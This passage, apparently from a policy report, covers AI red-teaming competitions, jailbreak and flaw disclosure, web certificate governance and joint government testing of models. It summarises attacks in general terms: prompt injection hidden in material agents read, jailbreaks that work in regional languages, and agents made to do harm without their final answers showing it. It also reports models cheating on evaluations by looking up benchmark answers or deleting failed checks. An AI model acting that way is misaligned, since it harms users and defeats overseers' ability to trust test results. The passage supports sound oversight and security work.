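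Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the accepted cases. That suggests weaker safeguards outside English, though many testers may have been more inventive in their own language. The 2026 round allows a more direct comparison. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to get simulated apps to leak protected information. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an app that leaked nothing to one participant who tried 58 techniques in English for over an hour. The same app leaked its secret in response to the first simple question in Khmer.

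IMDA planned to turn the 2024 data into benchmarks for testing other models. Although it is a regulator, it only urged developers to say clearly which languages their models handle well. Neither DEF CON nor the Singapore challenge left a clear public record of what the companies fixed afterwards.

### Gray Swan's competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs much larger competitions, with cash prizes. In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails or buying things. In one scenario, an agent worked as a medical clerk and participants tried to get another patient's records from it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules. All 22 models failed repeatedly in every kind of task. Instructions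 hidden in material the agent had to read worked almost five times as often as direct requests.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* names the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the $171,800 prize pool. Experts from the British and American government institutes calibrated the automated judges and heard appeals. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and they had to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. The organisers put 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark, which they planned to keep private to prevent people from misusing the attacks or training models just to pass it.

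Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up to this competition. Anthropic proposed it, and several providers helped the UK institute and Gray Swan design the scenarios. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without its final answer revealing that anything was wrong. Of their 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the tasks and models differed too much to tell from this whether agents had become safer.

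Each participating provider receives the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. OpenAI therefore doesn't automatically receive the attacks that worked on Claude, even though many of them also work on OpenAI's models. The British and American institutes receive everything. The public gets the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that do not work on any closed model in the competition. A bank or ministry can therefore see how the models rank but can't run the strongest attacks itself. It can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full benchmark.

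Hiding the models' names kept participants from favouring a company, but it could not prevent bias in the choice of scenarios. Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models ranked best. Gray Swan also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with providers, since it develops security tools, one of which Anthropic has used to test its models. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, and the government institutes helped with the scoring.

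### One report for every provider

People who find flaws outside competitions often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some forms required four or five fields and others nearly twenty. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that providers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

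In 2025, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, protection for researchers who act responsibly, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected provider (Stanford CRFM, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, 2025).

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working version of the form. It has six required fields. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because sending the evidence elsewhere may be illegal. Otherwise it produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can process. The reporter can keep the report or send it to chosen providers, security agencies and databases.

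Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta advised on the design, but no provider has to use the system. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), reports at first reached only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. If many more join, they may face the same flood of duplicate reports as open-source maintainers.

The coordination centre would be modelled on CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC tells all the affected companies about a flaw, gives them a limited time to fix it and then publishes an advisory. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a similar body for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It would also rate each jailbreak's severity, so that providers no longer graded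 reports about their own products.

Setting a publication date gives even a lone researcher some leverage, because a provider that does nothing will have to explain itself to its customers. The threat of publication is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because the provider knows that nobody responsible would publish working instructions for getting a model to help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or has had a reasonable time to do so. Users would then at least learn that the flaw existed and how long it lasted.

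Researchers also need protection. Since 2024, Longpre and others have asked providers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. A suspension can end a project because the researcher loses access to the model. But a provider's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose products contain its model.

### What providers allow

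In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed how the main American providers handled jailbreak reports from outsiders.

| Provider | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open to anyone, for the model Fable 5 | No payment or confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish after agreeing the timing and may tell other affected providers |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Paid programme for accepted researchers | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
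| OpenAI, the same weapons | Paid programme for accepted researchers | A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No guarantee of a reply |
| Meta | Excluded from its programme for reporting security flaws | None published for jailbreaks |

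In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a jailbreak could get its model to produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that programmes for reporting security flaws are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

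Providers often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so a researcher can't be sure that the programmes' legal protections, known as safe harbours, apply. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share safety information with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked them to publish how much they use the agreement.

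Some testers refuse to sign the confidentiality agreements, but only individually. As with the evaluators, a joint refusal might be more effective. If one person can write an attack that works on nine models, a provider that loses a few dozen of the best testers could miss much of what it hopes to learn.

Customers can share some information without the providers. In summer 2026 an alliance that includes Visa, BlackRock and Cloudflare drafted SAFE, a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and misbehaving agents. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and look for recurring failures. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the alliance had more than 120 members, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them. Members could still warn each other and change how they use a model, but they would need the provider to repair the model itself.

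### Do public comparisons put pressure on providers?

The organisers of all these exercises depended on the providers for something. Gray Swan, for example, asked some of them to switch off the extra filters that normally protect their models. Each provider also decides what to fix after seeing the results. The best argument that outsiders still have leverage is that no provider wants to come last in a public ranking. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American government institute CAISI, says such comparisons can help users judge the risks of models they might adopt. A group of buyers could go further and set a maximum success rate for attacks in their contracts.

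They would have to choose the number carefully. Participants in the 2026 competition could see much more of an agent's work than a real attacker normally would, and the filters were off. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security. The models' ranking is more reliable because it stayed fairly stable throughout the competition.

Google's models provide some evidence of improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, because participants developed some of the attacks against it. But there can be at most 369 such attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios), and without them the older model's rate would still be at least 36% and the newer one's at most 19%.

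The ranking can't have caused this improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro already existed when the paper came out. Google DeepMind had co-sponsored the 2025 competition and may have learned from it, or the gain may have come from the company's ordinary security work. Among the models Zou and colleagues tested in 2025, newer and more capable ones were not consistently harder to attack.

Providers keep paying for these contests. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced a 300,000-dollar challenge with leading AI companies, its largest prize pool so far. The companies presumably expect to gain something, which could be the attack data as much as a good ranking. Some companies seem less bothered by low grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has graded providers' safety practices since 2024. In summer 2026 it gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D- for risk assessment, and that August neither had a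 proper programme for jailbreak reports.

Anthropic's open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks has a clearer cause. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government reportedly shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic then created the channel and worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such jailbreaks. Researchers had been asking for open reporting for years, but Anthropic adopted it only after a government with the power to stop the product stepped in. Anthropic kept its confidential programme for jailbreaks that might help somebody make a biological weapon, an area where Barton-Cooper and Gleave see less outside pressure.

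## Standards bodies in web security and in European AI law

On the web, the power to stop a product belongs mainly to the browser makers: Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. For more than a decade they have used it to enforce rules on the companies that vouch for websites' identities.

OpenSSL can keep a bank customer's password secret on its way to a website, but the customer's browser must also make sure that the website really belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files:

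1. The bank creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and sends the other to an authority along with its web address.
2. The authority checks that the bank controls the address, for example by asking it to put a particular file on the site.
3. The authority signs a certificate that contains the address and the bank's public key.
4. When a customer visits the site, the browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its built-in list.

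If the authority is not on the list, the browser shows a warning that fills the screen, and many visitors turn back.

An authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any website. If one authority is careless, a criminal could get a certificate for the bank's address and pose as the bank, even if the bank uses a careful authority. This is close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link case, so every website owner has an interest in how the worst authority behaves.

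Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how an authority must check who controls a web address, how long a certificate may last, and how quickly the authority must cancel a faulty one. Browser makers also receive regular audit reports, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. But the Forum can't remove an authority from anybody's list of trusted authorities. DigiCert, itself an authority, points out that the companies whose software relies on certificates, above all Google, make that decision.

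In 2019 the browser makers in the Forum wanted to shorten the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to 13, so that faulty certificates would expire sooner. Most of the authorities voted against the proposal, and it failed. The following year Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 13 months. Other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply.

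### How Symantec and Entrust lost their place

Symantec, a large American security company, sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) traces Symantec's troubles to 2015, when Google discovered a Symantec certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Google found the certificate in a Certificate Transparency log, a publicly searchable record of certificates, and then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

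In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a researcher from outside the browser companies, found more suspicious certificates in the logs and posted them on a public forum for security professionals. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reported that Symantec had issued several of these certificates without the domain owners' request. According to CIO Dive, the investigation that followed found that Symantec had also let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight.

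HTML Goodies reports more than 30,000 improper certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127. The larger figure seems to include every certificate from partners whose checks Google no longer trusted, so it doesn't mean that 30,000 certificates went to the wrong people.

Google proposed severe restrictions on Symantec's certificates in March 2017. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes the plan that emerged in July after long debate on a public forum. Mozilla agreed to match Google's timetable, according to Rapid7 (2017). Chrome first stopped accepting new certificates from Symantec's old system. It then rejected those issued before June 2016, which carried the most risk, as Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains. It rejected the rest in October 2018.

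By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about 950 million dollars and a stake in the buyer, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017). Symantec still lost its place on the list, but websites had more than a year to replace their certificates because it was so large that a sudden removal would have broken a good part of the web.

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, lost its trusted status over less alarming faults. In *Entrust in Trouble*, Ristić (2024) describes persistent technical problems going back to 2020 and reports that Mozilla and others thought Entrust had handled them badly. In one case in 2024, more than 26,000 certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. An attacker could have done little with that mistake, but the shared rules required Entrust to cancel the certificates within five days, and at first it wanted to leave them in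 place.

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. DigiCert lists the final cut-off dates as 11 November for Google, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Older certificates kept working until they expired. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), website owners would then need a certificate from another of the many authorities on Chrome's list.

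In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but acknowledged that the company had issued faulty certificates. A week later, in *Restoring Trust* (2024), he promised to win back Entrust's place in Chrome. Instead, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in January 2025.

### Why the browser makers could enforce the rules

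Ayer couldn't punish Symantec, but he could search the logs without its permission and publish what he found where Google and Mozilla would read it. The evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum have far more staff than one researcher with a search tool, but they need a provider's consent to examine most of what matters.

The browser makers didn't have to hold a large coalition together. Well over half of the world's web users browse with Chrome, and no bank will keep a certificate that drives away half its customers. Once Google had decided to remove Symantec and Entrust, the two companies had little to gain from a side deal with anyone else. Their removal also caused little trouble for others, because one authority's certificate does the same job as another's and a website owner can switch without redesigning anything.

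The rules therefore depended on the power of a few very large gatekeepers, and small actors had to hope the gatekeepers would use that power well. Google also runs its own certificate authority, which competes with the ones it judges. Public debate and published evidence made it harder for Google to abuse its position, but website owners who disagreed had no vote.

Keeping a list of trusted certificate authorities involves reading audits, following up incidents and deciding which authorities to remove. Mozilla does much of this work in public, and many small software projects benefit from it without paying. Linux distributions reuse Mozilla's list, and the curl project converts it into a form that other programmers can download.

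This is free-riding, but it does little harm. Another copy of the list is almost no burden to Mozilla and makes Firefox users no less safe. Copying even adds to Mozilla's leverage, because all the software that copies the list will eventually drop any authority that Mozilla drops. The copiers take a small risk, because a plain copy may leave out conditions such as Entrust's cut-off date, and a program could then go on accepting certificates that Firefox rejects.

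### How Europe writes standards for the AI Act

Companies have a legal incentive to follow standards under the European Union's AI Act. The act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as managing risks and keeping humans in control, but leaves much of the detail to technical standards. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A company can comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

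In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Experts in the working groups of a joint committee, JTC 21, write drafts, and the public can then comment on them in a public enquiry. Each national body consults its own members before voting. The Commission then decides whether the result is good enough to list in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

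The committee does not publish its members' employers. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who had taken part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

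The European Commission responded by citing a survey, by a group within the committee, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because companies make up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list if consultants count as independents. But some of those consultants work for firms such as Deloitte, whose clients may include companies represented on the committee, and the committee doesn't require consultants to name their clients publicly. The list is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

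A count of representatives misses part of a large company's advantage, because a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and argue for the same position in each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed on, but they could influence it beforehand.

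A small firm or charity that wants to take part usually has to pay a membership fee to its national body. Its experts cover their own travel, and someone has to read the drafts. An expert from one non-profit waited nine months just to get access to the documents. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

The EU tries to make up for this by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. According to the Commission, they together receive about 4.2 million euros a year for work on all kinds of standards. They can take part in the discussions but can't vote. This is a familiar form of pooling, in which one body follows the drafts for thousands of small firms that could never send anyone. Its members don't have to raise all the money.

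### What small participants won, and how long it took

Large companies did not get everything they wanted. An expert who worked on both the European and international committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to become the AI Act's standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001. Other experts objected that it dealt with risks to the organisation using it, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

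The Commission agreed with the objectors and ruled the standard unsuitable. The committee wrote a European one in a working group led by Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The objecting experts had a good argument, but their main advantage was probably that the Commission could refuse to list whatever standard the committee produced.

That dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and the other standards are late too. The first deadline was April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably run into 2026. The standards bodies also missed the extended deadline. Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delays on the complexity of the subject, the bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee.

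In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on delayed standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, the national bodies can skip the final vote, and the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that people who don't belong to a national body can comment during the enquiry. The faster procedure makes commenting less useful to small organisations, because a good comment may come too late to change the first version that companies follow.

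By late October 2026, only one of the committee's standards had gained legal effect under the AI Act. On 19 October the Commission announced the Official Journal listing of that standard, EN 18286 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The committee had published others, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) counted 18 published standards and 35 in development in July.

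In May 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready. Companies may therefore get extra years without the obligations when JTC 21 is slow, which gives them a reason to stall. In the CA/Browser Forum, by contrast, the old rules stay in force when members can't agree on a new one, and a browser maker can act by itself. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that the JTC 21 delays might be intentional, but they suggested a different motive, that large technology companies preferred to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and Smith's explanations may fully account for the delays.

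In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules for writing its own specifications when full standards aren't ready (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). These changes would make stalling less rewarding but would also leave small participants more dependent on the Commission.

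Outsiders still find it hard to see who writes the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied that the committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration and found that the Commission properly reviews each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

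None of these standards directly covers frontier models. According to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was relying on its Code of Practice instead. The current standards work mostly affects a provider when it sells a high-risk system itself, or when a customer builds one on the provider's model and needs information to comply.

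### Who could turn away an AI model?

A standard can constrain a provider if someone can refuse its product for a breach and outsiders can tell when a breach has happened. Web certificates meet both conditions. Neither AEF-1, the AI evaluators' standard, nor the evaluation guidance from the network of government institutes has a gatekeeper who can refuse a product. Under the AI Act, authorities can act against a product, but most companies assess their own high-risk systems, and outsiders can't see whether a firm follows its quality management procedures.

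For frontier models, several kinds of organisation could in principle do what the browser makers do.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | How a provider might get round it | Ties to providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | To carry the provider's phone app | Serve people through a web page and businesses through a direct connection | Google makes its own models; Apple has built ChatGPT into its devices |
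| Cloud platforms | To sell the model, or to rent out computers to run it | Move to another platform or build its own data centres | Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI |
| Public buyers | To buy the model or products that contain it | Give up some government sales | Few investments, but many agencies already depend on the models |
| Insurers | To cover businesses that use the model | Promise to cover customers' losses itself, or wait for a less strict insurer | Fewer, though providers are also possible clients |

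Cloud platforms have the most leverage but the least reason to use it. Amazon would lose sales and part of the value of its investment if it turned Anthropic away, whereas Google lost nothing when Symantec's certificates disappeared from the web. A gatekeeper that competes with the provider has a motive to exclude it, so if Google removed ChatGPT from its app store over a safety standard, OpenAI could plausibly say that Google was getting rid of a rival. App stores and cloud platforms are therefore poor candidates to make such a decision, though they could carry out one made by someone more independent.

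Insurers have a better motive, because they pay when something goes wrong. They would need to know how much more often a model that fails the standard causes losses, and there is little reliable data on that. An insurer that overestimated the added risk would lose business to one that didn't ask whether a model met the standard.

Public buyers look more promising than any of the others, because small actors can be public buyers themselves. One ministry can't put much pressure on a provider, but many ministries with a shared purchasing rule might. If the rule were legally binding, individual ministries could not trade it away for a discount, just as European banks can't trade away their audit rights. But frontier models are much less interchangeable than certificates. A tax office may need months to test a replacement, and if every provider fails the standard, the office has no compliant provider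 to switch to.

Browser makers imposed a milder penalty on Entrust, refusing its new certificates but accepting existing ones until they expired. A public buyer could likewise keep its existing contracts but decline to adopt a provider's next model until the provider fixed the breach. The provider would lose future sales, but public services that rely on its current models, such as tax offices, would keep running.

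Buyers could start with rules whose violations anyone can see, such as requiring providers to publish a safety report before each release, accept jailbreak reports from outsiders, or let evaluators publish the terms of their access. Buyers could not use those rules to detect a model that deceives its testers. But Google also began without a complete public record of Symantec's certificates. After finding one bad certificate, it used its control over Chrome to make Symantec log the rest. A buyer with enough leverage could similarly make a provider publish its records of serious incidents, which researchers with no leverage could then search.

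## Government institutes that test AI models together

A public buyer with a safety rule has to check whether a model meets it, but few ministries employ anyone who can test one. Several governments have set up institutes that can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

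The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul that May and might have joined too, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that American officials then named Kenya as the last member for the time being. The network's mission statement described its members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

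In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that they committed to the science of measuring and evaluating AI, and that Britain became coordinator. The new name suits the work fairly well, because even in their first joint exercise the members had mostly studied how to test a model, and hardly at all whether the model was safe.

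### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, which they could run without special access because Meta had published its weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists the pilot's three public benchmarks: school maths problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and questions in fourteen languages. Its members suspected that good models already scored close to the maximum on the first two, but they mainly wanted to see whether three competent teams would get the same result from the same model.

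The model answered 96.4% of the maths problems correctly in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. Each team had first shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

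The teams' scores differed more on the reading test, though no team had made a mistake. On a scale that measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, the American team got 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. The American team had written detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. A buyer who compared an American score for one provider's model with a British score for another's could mistake a nine-point gap caused by testing methods for a difference between the models.

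The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. This may be partly because the American team, which ran this test, gave the model worked examples only in English.

The members presented a second exercise, on languages, in Paris in February 2025. They again chose models with public weights: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore and Japan led tests of whether the models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and another model graded the answers. Each member then checked the grades in the languages it knew.

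The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages. But human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A provider that relied on automatic grading could therefore be quite wrong about how well its safeguards work in Telugu. Reviewers could also interpret the same grading guide differently, even within one language.

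Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking skills. The test used 40 tasks from a public benchmark and 13,000 prompts from France, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations so that members could check whether the model's skills changed with the language. From the start, all the testers used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and they spent less time reconciling results than in the pilot. The members warned against treating any of the results as a judgement on whether a model was fit for release.

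In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. Singapore led one half of the work, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two models, one open and one closed, worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The members did not name the models. The published method does not seem to require more access to a closed model than a paying customer has.

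The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tests in English and slightly fewer in the other languages overall. The better agent's best result in any language was about 57%, and the other agent's was about 35%. The pass rate reached 60 to 70% for a few combinations of model and risk. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the highest rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and covered different topics, so the drop may exaggerate how much harder it is to keep agents safe.

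The judge models weren't reliable either. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and they were too lenient in most languages. Those error rates are at least as large as the gap between the two agents' best results.

In the other half of the exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the European Commission's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two open models, each varying different settings. Letting agents use 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines mattered more. The agents ran into them on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underrated the agents' abilities, which is a worse error than overrating them when checking whether a model is dangerous.

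### A guide for other evaluators

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had completed their first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. They wrote it for evaluators outside government, and much of it deals with problems they had encountered in the exercises.

One of these was the nine-point gap on the reading test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to look for a prompt that works well. But if the evaluator adjusts the prompt using the same questions that produce the reported score, the score will be inflated. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator uses two to five questions to get to know the model, 70 to 80% of the questions to improve the prompt, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final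 run.

They also want evaluators to keep full transcripts and record every setting, which is how the three teams in the pilot learned why their maths scores differed. If a model grades the answers, the evaluator should check a sample of its grades against human grades. Evaluators should also note which company's servers ran the model, because a model can perform differently on different services.

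The members warn that models sometimes cheat, for example by searching online for a benchmark's answers or deleting a check their work failed. They also say that measuring a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, signs of which appeared in Mythos Preview, is an open research problem.

The guide covers only existing tests with automatic grading. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, assessments by subject experts, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. These include most of the tests one would want for a dangerous model. The guide also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know what score should cause concern. The members took twenty months from their first meeting to agree on a guide of this scope, and they plan to cover agents next.

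They also left practical questions open, such as whether a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* had raised the second question in February. It also reported that the members and companies at the San Diego meeting could not agree on how flexible a standard template for test reports should be.

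Three members have since offered their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform, and to try light tests before expensive ones. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as how a jailbreak works. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete product instead of the model alone.

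### Who does the work

By testing together, the members have learned more about when two test results are comparable, and have checked models in more languages than any one institute could easily have covered. Small teams can also take part. In the 2025 exercises, a member could write tasks, translate them or read transcripts while another institute ran the tests. Australia brought in researchers from five outside organisations, including a university institute and a security firm, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

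The members differ a good deal in resources. Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The division of labour in the 2025 exercises gives some idea of which members do most of the work.

| Member | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
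|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led the language tests and ran them in all ten languages | Led the tests on leaks and fraud |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran the hacking tests | Led the hacking tests and ran part of them |
| Japan | Co-led the language tests; repeated those in Japanese | Translated tasks and checked grades |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin tests; helped analyse the hacking tests | Ran part of the hacking tests; translated tasks and checked grades |
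| France | Supplied 13,000 hacking prompts | Wrote tasks; repeated tests with other settings |
| South Korea | Translated hacking tasks | Repeated tests with other settings; read transcripts |
| European Union | Helped analyse the hacking tests | Ran part of the hacking tests; read transcripts |
| Canada | Checked grades | Translated tasks, checked grades and read transcripts |
| Kenya | Checked grades | Wrote and translated tasks, checked grades and read transcripts |
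| United States | Helped analyse the hacking tests | Not listed as a participant |

Britain and Singapore, which had also run tests in the 2024 pilot, did the most. This doesn't quite match Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, in which the largest member provides most of a shared good. Singapore has the smallest population of the ten, and the United States, with by far the largest economy, did less in each exercise than in the one before. The American government may have needed the Network less. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government has its own agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

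Free-riding seems to have been a fairly small problem for the others. The exercises were cheap compared with a full audit, and some contributions were hard to replace. If Kenya had not taken part in July 2025, the other members would have struggled to find staff who could check answers in Kiswahili.

The members have not tried to pressure a provider collectively. They claim no joint right to see unreleased models, issue no joint verdict on whether a provider should release one, and have no joint penalty for a provider that ignores a bad result. They have pooled the skills that oversight requires, but each government still has to arrange its own access to models and impose whatever consequences it can.

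### When Washington asked to test first

Even the best-funded institute had access only because the providers volunteered it. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited group of approved users without first letting the British institute test it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

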